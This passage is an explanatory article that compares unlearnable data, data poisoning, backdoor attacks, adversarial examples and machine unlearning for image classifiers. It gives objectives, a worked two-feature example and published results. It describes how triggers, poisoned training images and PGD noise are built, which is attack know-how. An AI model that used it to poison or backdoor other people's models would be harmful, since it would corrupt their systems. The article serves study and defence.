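# How unlearnable data differs from adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoors and machine unlearning

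## The five techniques and where each one intervenes

Unlearnable data is training data that its owner has altered slightly before release so that a machine-learning model trained on it performs badly on ordinary inputs. The usual purpose is to protect photographs, text and recordings from companies that gather them from the public internet to train models, often without asking. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea under that name and describes a typical case, a selfie that should still work as a profile photo after it is altered. Most of the research concerns images, but *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also covers methods for text, audio, medical scans and three-dimensional point clouds.

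Unlearnable data is similar enough to adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks and machine unlearning to be confused with them. Several of these techniques rely on changes too small to see, and researchers borrow methods and terms across all five. The clearest differences are when someone intervenes and what that person can no longer change afterwards.

### One classifier, from release to deletion

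Suppose a photographer puts three thousand pictures of birds on her website, each captioned with the species. A company that makes a bird-identification app copies them, along with pictures from thousands of other sites, and uses them all to train an image classifier. This is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A year after the app goes on sale, the photographer finds out and asks the company to take her pictures out of the model.

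At release she is the *data owner*, and she has full control over her files for the last time. To make them unlearnable, she adds a *perturbation*, a small change to the pixels, to each picture before uploading it. Researchers commonly cap this change at 8/255 per pixel value, which means that no value moves by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People generally do not notice a change this small. The captions stay correct. According to Huang and colleagues, she has access only to her own share of what the company will collect, cannot interfere with training, and cannot revise the pictures once she has made them unlearnable. The last limit matters because the company can keep its copies and wait for better tools. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) treat it as an argument against relying on such data for privacy, since whatever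 she publishes has to withstand methods that nobody has invented yet.

The next stage is collection. Here the company is the *model trainer*, the party who gathers data and trains on it, with or without permission. It may have little idea who supplied each picture or why, which leaves it open to *data poisoning*, in which someone inserts or modifies training examples to damage the resulting model. A rival firm, for instance, might upload doctored bird pictures to photo-sharing sites. If the rival wants the app to get worse at everything, the attack is *availability poisoning*, also known as indiscriminate poisoning. If it wants errors on one or a few chosen inputs, such as a particular photograph of a rare hawk, the attack is *targeted poisoning*. Some poisoners choose the labels as well as the images. Security researchers call an attack "clean-label" when the poisoner can't choose the labels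 because somebody else does the labelling.

Once training starts, a poisoner can no longer influence the model unless the company keeps retraining it on new data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists a handful of real poisoning incidents, including attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In all of them, the attackers relied on the model's owner continuing to update it.

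A *backdoor* usually also enters through the training data, but the attacker has to act again when the model is in use. In the simplest version, the attacker pastes a small patch, the *trigger*, onto some training images and relabels them all "sparrow". The classifier learns to associate the patch with that label. It still names birds correctly in ordinary pictures, but it labels any bird "sparrow" when the patch is present. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. They also describe backdoors planted without changing the data, for example by tampering with the training code when a company has outsourced training.

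During training itself only the trainer acts. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works on unlearnable data and machine unlearning, assume that the trainer has full control over the model's design, its starting values and the training procedure. The classifier is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and a *loss* function measures how wrong its answers are. The common choice is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With ten species and pure guessing, p is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.30. A model that gives the right species a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the average loss over the *training set*:

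θ* = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here f_θ is the classifier with parameters θ, x_i is the i-th of n training images, y_i is its label and L is the loss.

A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will work on new images, because a network can fit its training images using features that don't help with other images. So the company also needs a *test set*, images that the model has not seen. The share of unaltered, unseen images that the model labels correctly is its *clean test accuracy*, and researchers usually judge unlearnable data by how much it lowers this accuracy. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a standard network's clean test accuracy was 94.77% after training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 19.93% after training on the altered version.

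Testing on images that aren't clean could hide the damage. If the photographer had given all her sparrows one shared perturbation, and the company had taken its test set from her pictures, the test sparrows would carry the same perturbation as the training sparrows, and the model might still label them correctly.

Once the app is on sale, the model's parameters stay fixed, so an attacker who wants a wrong answer has to change the input. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered at the time of use so that an already trained model gets it wrong. The training data can be clean. The attacker does need knowledge of the model's internals, the ability to send it queries, or a substitute model on which to compute a perturbation that also fools the target. The attack affects only the altered input, and the model handles ordinary photographs as usual.

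Adversarial examples and backdoors can look identical from outside. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who misled deployed face recognition systems with printed glasses frames, and others who poisoned such systems so that sunglasses acted as a trigger. To tell which attack was under way, an observer would need to know whether anybody had tampered with the model before it was deployed, which a photograph of the wearer would not show.

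*Machine unlearning* comes last, after the model has been trained. It changes the model to remove the influence of chosen training data, called the *forget set*, which here is the photographer's three thousand pictures. She can only request this, since the company holds the parameters and has to do the work. Her leverage is legal, and Zhang and colleagues point to deletion rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law. The company can retrain from scratch without her pictures, which is exact unlearning, or adjust the existing parameters to approximate that result with less computation. Either way, it wants the app to still name birds well. It cannot change copies of the old model that other people already have.

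The same owner can also use both unlearnable data, which is prepared before training, and machine unlearning, which happens after it. Zhang and colleagues expect models to learn some useful information even from altered data, so an owner who released unlearnable pictures might still discover the misuse and demand that the trainer remove whatever the model learned from them.

Researchers usually evaluate each technique with its own measure. For backdoors and targeted poisoning, they report the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered or targeted inputs that receive the label the attacker chose. For unlearning, the natural comparison is with a second model trained without the forget set.

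| Technique | Stage | Who acts | What they alter | Intended effect | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable data | Before release | Data owner | Their own training examples, leaving labels correct | A model trained on them does badly on ordinary inputs | Clean test accuracy |
| Data poisoning | Before training, usually through collection | Anyone who can get examples into the training set | Training examples, sometimes labels | Poor performance overall (availability) or errors on a few chosen inputs (targeted) | Clean test accuracy (availability); attack success rate (targeted) |
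| Backdoor | Before or during training, and again at use | An attacker who can reach both the training process and later inputs | Training examples or code, then the input | The attacker's chosen label when the trigger is present, normal behaviour otherwise | Attack success rate, alongside clean test accuracy |
| Adversarial example | Use | Anyone who can alter an input | The input alone | A wrong answer on that input | Accuracy on altered inputs, or attack success rate |
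| Machine unlearning | After training | Model trainer, often at a data owner's request | The model's parameters | A model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set | Comparison with a model trained without the forget set |

### Where NIST's taxonomy puts them

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models, including classifiers, by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They distinguish three goals. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's use of the system, an integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs an attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the data or the model.

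Evasion, this scheme's term for attacks with adversarial examples, is an integrity violation at the deployment stage. Targeted and backdoor poisoning are also integrity violations, but they happen at the training stage. Availability poisoning happens at the training stage too, but it is classed as an availability breakdown because it degrades the model on all inputs. Machine unlearning is listed as a possible remedy for privacy leaks, not as an attack.

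The NIST taxonomy has no category or glossary entry for unlearnable data. The closest fit is clean-label poisoning under the heading of availability, where one of the two neural-network papers that Vassilev and colleagues cite is titled *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*. The taxonomy therefore classes a protective method as an attack and the data owner as the attacker. This is defensible for a security taxonomy, since the company's classifier performs just as badly whether the photographer meant to protect her pictures or to sabotage the app. But readers can't tell from the NIST category whether a given alteration was protection or sabotage.

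The research literature on unlearnable data assigns the roles the other way round. Huang and colleagues call the data owner the defender, as do Zhang and colleagues, who also call the unauthorised trainer the adversary. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call any attempt to learn from an unlearnable dataset an attack. A sentence such as "the attack raised accuracy to 80%" therefore makes sense in one paper but looks like a mistake to a reader who has just come from another. The terms "data owner" and "model trainer" avoid this problem because they describe what each party holds or does without labelling either one the attacker or defender.

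### Names that mislead

"Unlearnable" here means "cannot be learned", though it can also be read as "can be unlearned", especially by readers who know the related field of machine unlearning. A dataset is unlearnable if training on it gives poor results, whereas unlearning is something a trainer does to a model after training it.

A model can still fit data that is called "unlearnable". Huang and colleagues built their method on *error-minimising noise*, a perturbation that makes a training example too easy to fit, so the loss on the altered pictures drops readily. The model then performs poorly on other pictures, which a trainer who watches only the training loss may not notice.

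This kind of dataset has several other names. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues list availability attacks, generalization attacks and delusive attacks, but often just write "poisons". *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) gives the same list, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) adds "perturbative availability poisons". The names mostly reflect which group published which method, so a search for only one will miss part of the literature.

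The term "availability attack" needs the most care. In papers on unlearnable data, it means altering the training set, and Zhang and colleagues use "availability poisoning" and "unlearnability" for the same thing. The NIST taxonomy's availability category is much wider and includes energy-latency attacks, in which someone sends a deployed model inputs that make it run slowly or use more power, without altering the training data.

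Authors also disagree about which early work counts as unlearnable data. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that one carefully optimised training sample could badly disrupt a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* lists this among the earliest unlearnable examples, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe it as an early data poisoning attack. The second description seems better, because planting one harmful sample in somebody else's training set has little in common with altering one's own collection before publishing it.

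A newer use of the word "unlearnable" doesn't involve tampering. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, in which a language model attempts problems, here in mathematics, and a program rewards it for correct final answers. They took the hard problems, which a model solved less than 10% of the time at the start, and called a problem unlearnable if the model found at least one correct answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. Across three language models, between 16.7% and 30.2% of the hard problems met this definition.

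Nobody had altered those problems, and Chen and colleagues trace the failure to flaws in how the models represent them internally. The models' success rate on these problems stays low throughout training, whereas a model trained on Huang and colleagues' altered pictures fits them easily but fails on everything else.

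## Sorting a method by its objective and by the inputs it affects

Knowing when someone intervenes rules out some of the five techniques but rarely leaves just one. Unlearnable data, data poisoning and most backdoors all begin with altered training examples, which may look alike. The techniques differ in what the alteration is meant to achieve, which researchers write as an optimisation problem. Each problem implies that the finished model will fail on different inputs.

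### Five objectives in one notation

L(x, y; θ) is the loss of a classifier with parameters θ on an input x with label y. The perturbation δ is within the usual size limit, and E[…] is the average over ordinary inputs like those in a test set.

People who alter training data can influence the model only through the training that follows. If training example i carries the perturbation δ_i, the training formula given earlier becomes

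θ(δ) = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(x_i + δ_i, y_i; θ)

The notation θ(δ) means that the parameters depend on all the perturbations together. For any example the person doesn't control, δ_i is 0.

| Technique | Objective |
|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Maximise L(x + δ, y; θ) over δ, with θ fixed |
| Unlearnable data and availability poisoning | Maximise E[L(x, y; θ(δ))] over δ_1, …, δ_n |
| Targeted poisoning | Minimise L(x₀, y′; θ(δ)) + E[L(x, y; θ(δ))] over δ_1, …, δ_n |
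| Backdoor | Minimise E[L(x + τ, y′; θ(δ))] + E[L(x, y; θ(δ))] over δ_1, …, δ_n |
| Machine unlearning | Bring U(θ, F) close to the parameters that training would give without F |

Here x₀ is one chosen input, y′ is the label the attacker wants, τ is the trigger, F is the forget set and U is the unlearning procedure.

In the formula for an adversarial example, the attacker varies a single perturbation δ and leaves the model unchanged. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the only weights in this formula are those of an untampered model. The survey defines the field by three conditions: the change is hard to notice, predictions on unaltered inputs stay correct, and predictions on altered inputs go wrong. Unlearnable data is designed to break the second condition, which may be why it doesn't fit any of the survey's three types of attack.

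Unlearnable data involves two nested optimization problems. The trainer chooses θ to lower the loss on the altered examples, and the data owner, anticipating this, chooses the perturbations to maximize the loss of the resulting θ on clean inputs. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) and *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) both state this objective, though the first calls it poisoning and the second calls it a "delusive attack". Zhang and colleagues use a threshold instead of a maximum. A model trained on the altered data should, with high probability, score below some small value on clean inputs, whichever training algorithm the trainer uses.

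This formula states a goal that hardly anybody computes directly, because an exact solution for a neural network would mean tracing the effect of each adjustment to the noise through an entire training run. Huang and colleagues instead choose noise that lowers the training loss, while Fowl and colleagues choose noise that raises the loss of a model they have already trained. Both methods aim to ruin clean test accuracy, but sorting them by whether they lower or raise a loss would put them in opposite categories and class the second as adversarial examples.

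Availability poisoning has the same formula as unlearnable data, so the mathematics can't tell them apart. Targeted poisoning keeps the nested structure but singles out one input, x₀, which the attacker wants the model to label y′. The extra term keeps the loss low on everything else. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, give this form and obtain the backdoor objective by replacing the chosen input with inputs that carry a trigger. (They also merge all the poisoning objectives into one formula with two coefficients. The signs printed there for the second coefficient are the reverse of what their separate formulas require.)

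A backdoor attack aims to keep the model accurate on clean inputs while making it behave as the attacker intends when the trigger is present. Cinà and colleagues distinguish a trigger from an adversarial perturbation by timing, since the attacker chooses the trigger before training and the perturbation at test time.

Machine unlearning aims only to match a model trained without the forget set, so its objective doesn't require the model to fail on any input. Because training involves random choices, formal definitions compare how likely unlearning and retraining without the forget set are to produce particular parameters, rather than comparing two individual models.

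### A sorting procedure

The first distinction is when somebody made the change and what they changed. A change to a finished model's input is an adversarial example or the activation of a backdoor. If the trainer changed a finished model's parameters to remove the influence of some data, the method is unlearning. An outsider can also edit parameters, for instance by flipping bits in a device's memory. Wu and colleagues call this a weight attack, and it falls outside the five techniques because it plants unwanted behaviour without touching the training data. A change to training data could be unlearnable data, poisoning or a backdoor, but not unlearnable data if the labels were altered.

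Methods also differ in which inputs they are meant to make a model get wrong. Unlearnable data and availability poisoning are meant to cause errors on ordinary inputs in general, which *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) calls "unspecified test samples". Targeted poisoning is meant to cause an error on a chosen input, a backdoor on any input with the trigger, and an adversarial example only on the altered input itself. Machine unlearning is not meant to cause errors on any inputs, even those in the forget set. A bird classifier that has forgotten the photographer's sparrow pictures should still recognise the birds in most of them, because it learned what sparrows look like from other people's pictures.

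These answers depend on an honest description of the method, which may be missing. Measurements can check it. The tester needs the suspect model and, ideally, a reference model of the same design, trained on data known to be clean. Besides clean inputs, three kinds of test input are useful:

- Perturbed inputs carry the perturbation in question, whether it comes from the altered training data or somebody computed it against the finished model.
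- Triggered inputs carry the suspected trigger. The tester should leave out any whose correct label is already the one the attacker wants.
- Targeted inputs are the specific ones that the attacker is thought to have chosen, without alteration.

| Technique | Clean | Perturbed | Triggered | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable data or availability poisoning | Far below the reference | High if each input carries its own class's perturbation | No trigger intended | As poor as other clean inputs |
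| Targeted poisoning | Close to the reference | Close to clean accuracy | No effect | Attacker's label |
| Backdoor | Close to the reference | Correct, unless the perturbation is the trigger | Attacker's label | Correct |
| Adversarial example | Same as the reference | Low | No effect | Correct until altered |

For unlearning, the reference is the model trained without the forget set, and the unlearned model should give similar results on every kind of input. According to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, researchers have no unified criteria for unlearnability, so there is no agreed cutoff for how far below the reference a model trained on unlearnable data must perform.

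Low clean accuracy alone proves little, since a bug or a shortage of data would also cause it. Accuracy on perturbed inputs is better evidence. In *CUDA*, Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) made CIFAR-10 unlearnable by blurring the images of each class with a filter randomly generated for that class. A network trained on the blurred images scored 18.48% on clean test images, but 99.91% when they blurred each test image with the filter for its class. When they swapped the filters between classes, accuracy fell to 2.53%, well below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network was classifying images by their filter rather than their content. To rule out blur itself as the cause, they trained another network on images all blurred with the same filter, and it scored 90.47% on clean images.

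This check is harder with sample-wise noise, because each perturbation is made for one training image and there is none to copy onto a new test image. A data owner who has kept the original files can instead test the model on those. Fowl and colleagues found that models trained on their altered images couldn't classify even the clean originals. A model that had only memorised its training images would probably do much better, since the originals look almost identical to the altered versions.

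High clean accuracy doesn't rule out an attack either. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and checks its accuracy before accepting it. A model damaged by ordinary availability poisoning would fail this check, but one with a backdoor would pass, so the customer also needs to test the model on inputs containing the trigger. Some adversarial perturbations work on many images and can look like triggers, so the reference model is useful here too. If the pattern also causes errors in that model, which was trained on clean data, the pattern can work without a backdoor.

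Poor accuracy under an adversarial attack is not a sign of tampering, because ordinary models trained without adversarial examples have it too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, note it in both backdoored models and models trained on unlearnable data, and attribute it to the same lack of adversarial examples in training.

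That paper is mainly about a false alarm that this procedure could raise. Adversarial training uses inputs perturbed afresh at each training step, and a fast version computes each perturbation in a single step. Sometimes the model learns to recognise those particular perturbations without becoming robust. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, such a model scored 80.80% on clean images and 76.62% on images perturbed as in training, but 0% against a stronger, ten-step attack. They found patterns in the perturbations that acted like a trigger for each class, although no outsider had tampered with the data. A tester who finds trigger-like behaviour should therefore ask how the model was trained before blaming whoever supplied the data.

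### A worked example with two features

The following example is invented, and its figures are calculated, not experimental results. Two equally common classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has two features. Feature s is normally distributed with mean 2y (+2 in one class and −2 in the other) and standard deviation 1. Feature t has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. If the inputs were photos of birds, s could measure plumage and t could measure a faint colour cast from the camera.

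The classifier is a linear discriminant, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total. Because the features are independent, each weight is proportional to half the gap between the class means, divided by the variance. On clean data this gives 2/1² = 2 for s and 0/0.01² = 0 for t. The classifier therefore ignores t and makes a mistake only when s lies more than two standard deviations from its mean toward the other class, which gives an accuracy of 97.7%.

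Now the data owner adds 0.1y to t in every training example, which raises t by 0.1 in the positive class and lowers it by 0.1 in the negative class. The labels stay correct. The weight for s is still 2, but the weight for t becomes 0.1/0.01² = 1,000, which is 500 times as much. Dividing both by 2 gives a simpler score with the same sign:

score = s + 500t

For a positive training example, the score averages 2 + 50 = 52, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1. A mistake would require the score to fall about ten standard deviations below its average, so training accuracy is practically 100%. A clean positive input lacks the planted 50, so its score averages only 2. The weight of 500 still multiplies the natural variation in t, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. Because the score's overall standard deviation is still 5.1, its sign is correct only about 65% of the time.

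Suppose somebody instead sets the weight on t to 50 by hand, creating a backdoor with t = +0.1 as its trigger. The spread on clean inputs is then √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, and clean accuracy is about 96%. Setting t to +0.1 adds 5 to the score, which moves the average score of negative inputs from −2 to +3, so the classifier labels more than 99% of them +1.

| Model | Weight on t, relative to s | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with 0.1y added to t | Negative inputs labelled +1 when t = +0.1 |
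|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Trained on altered data | 500 | 65.3% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Weight set by hand | 50 | 96.3% | Nearly 100% | 99.9% |
| Retrained without the altered data | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The trigger also works on the model trained on unlearnable data, slightly more reliably than on the backdoored model. A tester who measured only the attack success rate would call both models backdoored. Clean accuracy distinguishes them, which fits the argument by Huang and colleagues, who rejected backdoors as a way to protect data because backdoors do not harm performance on clean data.

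The discriminant would also arrive at a weight of 50, without anyone setting it, if the owner shifted t by only 0.01y instead of 0.1y. Clean accuracy would fall to 92.1% with a shift of 0.02y, 77.1% with 0.05y and 57.9% with 0.2y. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that a weak perturbation barely affects clean accuracy in neural networks, but there accuracy collapses past a critical strength, while in this example it declines gradually. They conclude that backdoors and unlearnable data are both cases of a model relying too heavily on a trigger. The example supports this account of the mechanism, but the two aren't interchangeable in practice, because an owner whose perturbation is too weak has failed to protect the data and may have left behind a model that a trigger can control.

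The discriminant would also learn a weight of about 50 if the owner used the full shift of 0.1y on only 91% of the training data. The clean 9% makes t a less reliable predictor of the label, which reduces its weight by a factor of ten. Sadasivan and colleagues found that clean data had a comparable effect on a real network, whose clean test accuracy was 18.48% when they altered all of the training images and 85.61% when they altered 80%.

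An adversarial example does not change the model's weights. If an attacker lowers s from 1.2 to −0.1 for a positive input, the model trained on clean data misclassifies that input, but its weights are still 1 and 0 and its accuracy on other inputs is still 97.7%. If the attacker could change each feature by at most 0.1, the best attack on every test input would lower accuracy from 97.7% to 97.1%. The data owner lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points under the same limit by changing the data before training.

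For unlearning, the forget set is the altered examples. If the trainer also has clean examples, retraining on those alone returns the weight on t to 0 and the accuracy to 97.7%. If every example was altered, the trainer has no data left for retraining. The trainer could also set the weight on t to 0 directly, and anyone could confirm that the result matches the retrained model because there are only two weights to compare. Unlearning raises accuracy here, but that isn't its purpose. If the forget set had contained only clean examples, accuracy would have been about 97.7% before and after unlearning.

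Tao and colleagues analysed a related problem, also with labels of +1 and −1 and normally distributed features. Their problem has one strong feature and many weak ones, which carry a little real information. They proved that strengthening the weak features in the training data reduces accuracy on clean inputs, because the best classifier for the altered data relies on them too much. Reversing the weak features, so that they point to the wrong class, reduces accuracy more. The example above uses only strengthening, and its t carries no real information before the change.

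### Limits of the two-feature example

The classifier in the example is given s, whereas a neural network has to learn its own features from pixels, so the example doesn't show how much a network learns about the real content of unlearnable images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by keeping a trained network's internal features and fitting only a new final layer on 5,000 clean images. Test accuracy reached 69.99% for a network trained on the images altered by Fowl and colleagues, compared with 35.97% for an untrained network. The trained network had learned useful features, but they were outweighed, much as s is in the example. With the class-wise noise of Huang and colleagues, accuracy was 34.09%, so the network seems to have learned little of use.

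Feature t also separates the altered classes with a single cutoff, which suggests that unlearnable data needs perturbations that a linear classifier can separate. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a counterexample in noise built from autoregressive patterns, in which each pixel value depends on its neighbours. A linear classifier given only this noise labelled 39.58% of it correctly, compared with 53.88% of clean images, but the noise made the dataset unlearnable.

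The discriminant in the example calculates its weights in one step, so its training can't be stopped early. Networks learn gradually. When Huang and colleagues gave each class its own random noise, the network learned useful content at first and later lost accuracy on clean images, so a trainer could get around the noise by stopping after about 15 passes through the data.

With only two features, small changes also can't add up to much. An image has thousands of pixel values, and an attacker can push all of them slightly in a harmful direction, which makes adversarial examples far more effective than in the example, where the drop was only from 97.7% to 97.1%. A perturbation is also easier to hide in an image. In the example, the owner moved t by ten times its standard deviation, and a trainer who plotted it would see two separate clusters. A linear classifier divides its inputs with a straight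 line, which can't bend around a single point. The example therefore has no good counterpart to targeted poisoning, where the model must misclassify one photograph of a hawk and still get similar photographs right.

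## Telling unlearnable data from adversarial examples

Much the same code can produce an adversarial example or an unlearnable training image. Some images work as both, fooling an already trained classifier and ruining a new one that trains on them. The noise alone therefore doesn't show which technique somebody is using.

### How each kind of noise is computed

Both calculations rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. To make an adversarial example, the attacker keeps the model's parameters θ fixed and moves the image x in small steps that raise the loss:

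x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y; θ)))

Here t counts the steps and α is the step size. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. Clip then keeps each value within a set limit, usually 8/255, of the original image. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent (PGD), even though here it increases the loss, and it produces *error-maximising noise*. In a class-targeted version, the attacker chooses a wrong label and reduces the loss for that label. The cruder fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step.

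The error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues comes from the same update with a minus sign in place of the plus. Suppose a pixel has the value 120, its gradient stays positive, the limit is 8 and the step size is 0.8. In ten steps, the adversarial update moves the pixel to 128 and the error-minimising update moves it to 112, and clipping then holds it there. The error-minimising update makes the classifier more confident in the correct label, such as "sparrow" for a picture of a sparrow.

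A finished model already fits its training images and leaves little loss to remove. Huang and colleagues compute the noise while a surrogate model is still learning, which gives two nested minimisations:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ [min over δ_i of L(x_i + δ_i, y_i; θ)]

Adversarial training has the same outer minimisation but a maximisation inside the brackets. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used a standard 18-layer network called ResNet-18 as the surrogate and alternated between the two problems:

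1. Train the surrogate for ten steps on images that carry the current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and go through all the training images, updating the noise on each one 20 times to lower its loss.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the altered images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to the first step.

This produces sample-wise noise. For class-wise noise, the method goes through the images in turn and makes a single update to the class's shared perturbation for each one, so that it doesn't become too specific to any one image. Huang and colleagues computed the shared perturbation from a fifth of the training images, stopped at an error rate of 10%, and added it to every image in the class. This took about 10% of the time of a normal training run, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise, but a pattern repeated across a whole class is easier to expose.

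Sample-wise noise cut a new ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%, and class-wise noise cut it to 16.42%. The noise also worked on networks other than the surrogate, so an owner doesn't have to know which network the trainer will choose. With sample-wise noise, accuracy fell from 95.04% to 20.25% on DenseNet-121, a deeper design, and from 91.27% to 29.00% on the older VGG-11.

She may not need to compute the noise on her own pictures. Huang and colleagues computed class-wise noise on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. They matched each CIFAR-10 class to a similar ImageNet class, such as hummingbirds for birds. Three networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise added scored about 10%.

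In another experiment, they took an older adversarial attack that looks for a small change leading to a chosen wrong label, and set the chosen label to the correct one. The resulting noise was only slightly less effective than their own.

### Adversarial examples as training data

Fowl and colleagues left the sign unchanged. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and ran 250 steps of PGD against it, turning every training image into an adversarial example. Each image kept its original label, so a dog that the ResNet-18 now classified as a cat was still labelled "dog". They then trained networks from scratch on these images.

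A ResNet-18's clean test accuracy fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. Four other network designs scored between 6.11% and 10.98%. Under the same conditions, Fowl and colleagues measured 19.85% for error-minimising noise and 90.52% for random noise. Halving the limit to 4/255 weakened their own noise, leaving accuracy at 40.14%.

The new network labelled 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the clean originals. The originals work as adversarial examples for this network, since each one differs only slightly from an image that the network classifies correctly.

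Fowl and colleagues explain this with an idea from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. Images contain faint features that people don't notice but that help a network classify them. When PGD alters an image of a dog so that a network classifies it as a cat, it adds faint features of cats. A new network trained on that image with the label "dog" learns to associate those features with dogs, so it misclassifies clean images of cats as dogs. New networks should therefore confuse the same pairs of classes that the attack linked, and Fowl and colleagues confirmed this with class-targeted noise. Such systematic mistakes would also explain how accuracy can fall below 10%.

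If the altered images contain useful features under the wrong labels, relabeling the images should make them usable for training. Fowl and colleagues replaced the original labels with the surrogate's mistaken predictions and trained another ResNet-18. Clean test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when each label was the surrogate's full set of class probabilities, and to 78.98% when it was the single most likely class.

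Part of that recovery could have come from the labels, because a surrogate's predictions contain information about how it separates the classes. As a control, Fowl and colleagues had the surrogate assign CIFAR-10 labels to photographs of house numbers, then trained a network on them. It scored 30.19% on CIFAR-10, so the labels carry some information, but much less than the network gained from the altered images. They also relabelled the altered images and removed every photograph of a cat. The network trained on the rest could still recognise clean cats, which it had learned from images of other things that the attack had pushed toward the cat class.

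Relabelling won't help a company that has scraped such images. The company would need the surrogate's predictions to choose the new labels, and it doesn't have the clean data needed to train the surrogate.

Fowl and colleagues made images that are adversarial examples when given to a trained model and unlearnable data when used for training. Other unlearnable data is made without raising or lowering a loss. Zhang and colleagues put these methods in a third group, defined by needing no gradients. One of them, the one-pixel shortcut, changes the same pixel in every image of a class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images changed this way, and it reached only 15.35% accuracy on clean images, although the change to that pixel can exceed the usual limit on perturbation size.

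### Why Huang and colleagues found the opposite

Huang and colleagues had also tried adding error-maximising noise to training data. They reported that a network was robust to it when each image had its own perturbation, and concluded that error-minimising noise was the only effective sample-wise kind. Class-wise error-maximising noise partly worked, but a trainer who stopped early could still reach about 50% accuracy.

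Several groups have since repeated the experiment by Fowl and colleagues with a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was 7.96% for Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 11.21% in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) and 19.11% in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. Sample-wise error-maximising noise can clearly make data unlearnable, but it is still unclear why the earlier attempt failed. Fowl and colleagues and the earlier team both used a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on clean data and a limit of 8/255. The table lists the main differences between their experiments, with clean accuracies from the ablation experiments of Fowl and colleagues.

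| Setting | Noise that failed | Noise that worked | Clean accuracy when this setting varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD steps | 20 | 250 | 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100, 6.25% with 250 |
| Class targets | No | Both versions tried | 6.25% without, 7.25% with |
| Random image transformations while computing the noise | None reported | Yes | 6.96% without, 6.17% with (using a different optimiser) |

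*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* attributes the disagreement to the number of steps, and there is good evidence that steps matter. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), accuracy with class-targeted noise fell from 61.84% at 10 steps to 11.59% at 100 and 8.15% at 250.

Neither series includes 20 steps, however. The results for 10 and 50 steps suggest that 20 would leave accuracy somewhere between about 17% and 62%. That would be serious damage, whereas Huang and colleagues' network withstood the noise, so the number of steps is probably not the whole explanation.

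Chance may also have contributed. Fowl and colleagues found that some batches of noise without class targets did much less damage than others. They suspect that the random starting point determines which wrong classes the images drift toward. If most images drift toward the same few classes, the added features carry little information about the original labels, and a network may ignore them. The figures they published for this noise come from one of their more damaging batches, and Huang and colleagues may have happened to generate a weak one.

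Class targets avoid this problem because every class gets its own wrong class. They made little difference on CIFAR-10, at least compared with a good untargeted batch, but a large difference on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 66.56% without noise, 36.63% with untargeted noise and 1.45% with class-targeted noise.

Huang and colleagues showed that one 20-step recipe failed, but they drew a much broader conclusion. Tracing the failure to a particular setting would require an experiment that changes their recipe one setting at a time, and none of these papers reports one.

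### Explanations of why training fails

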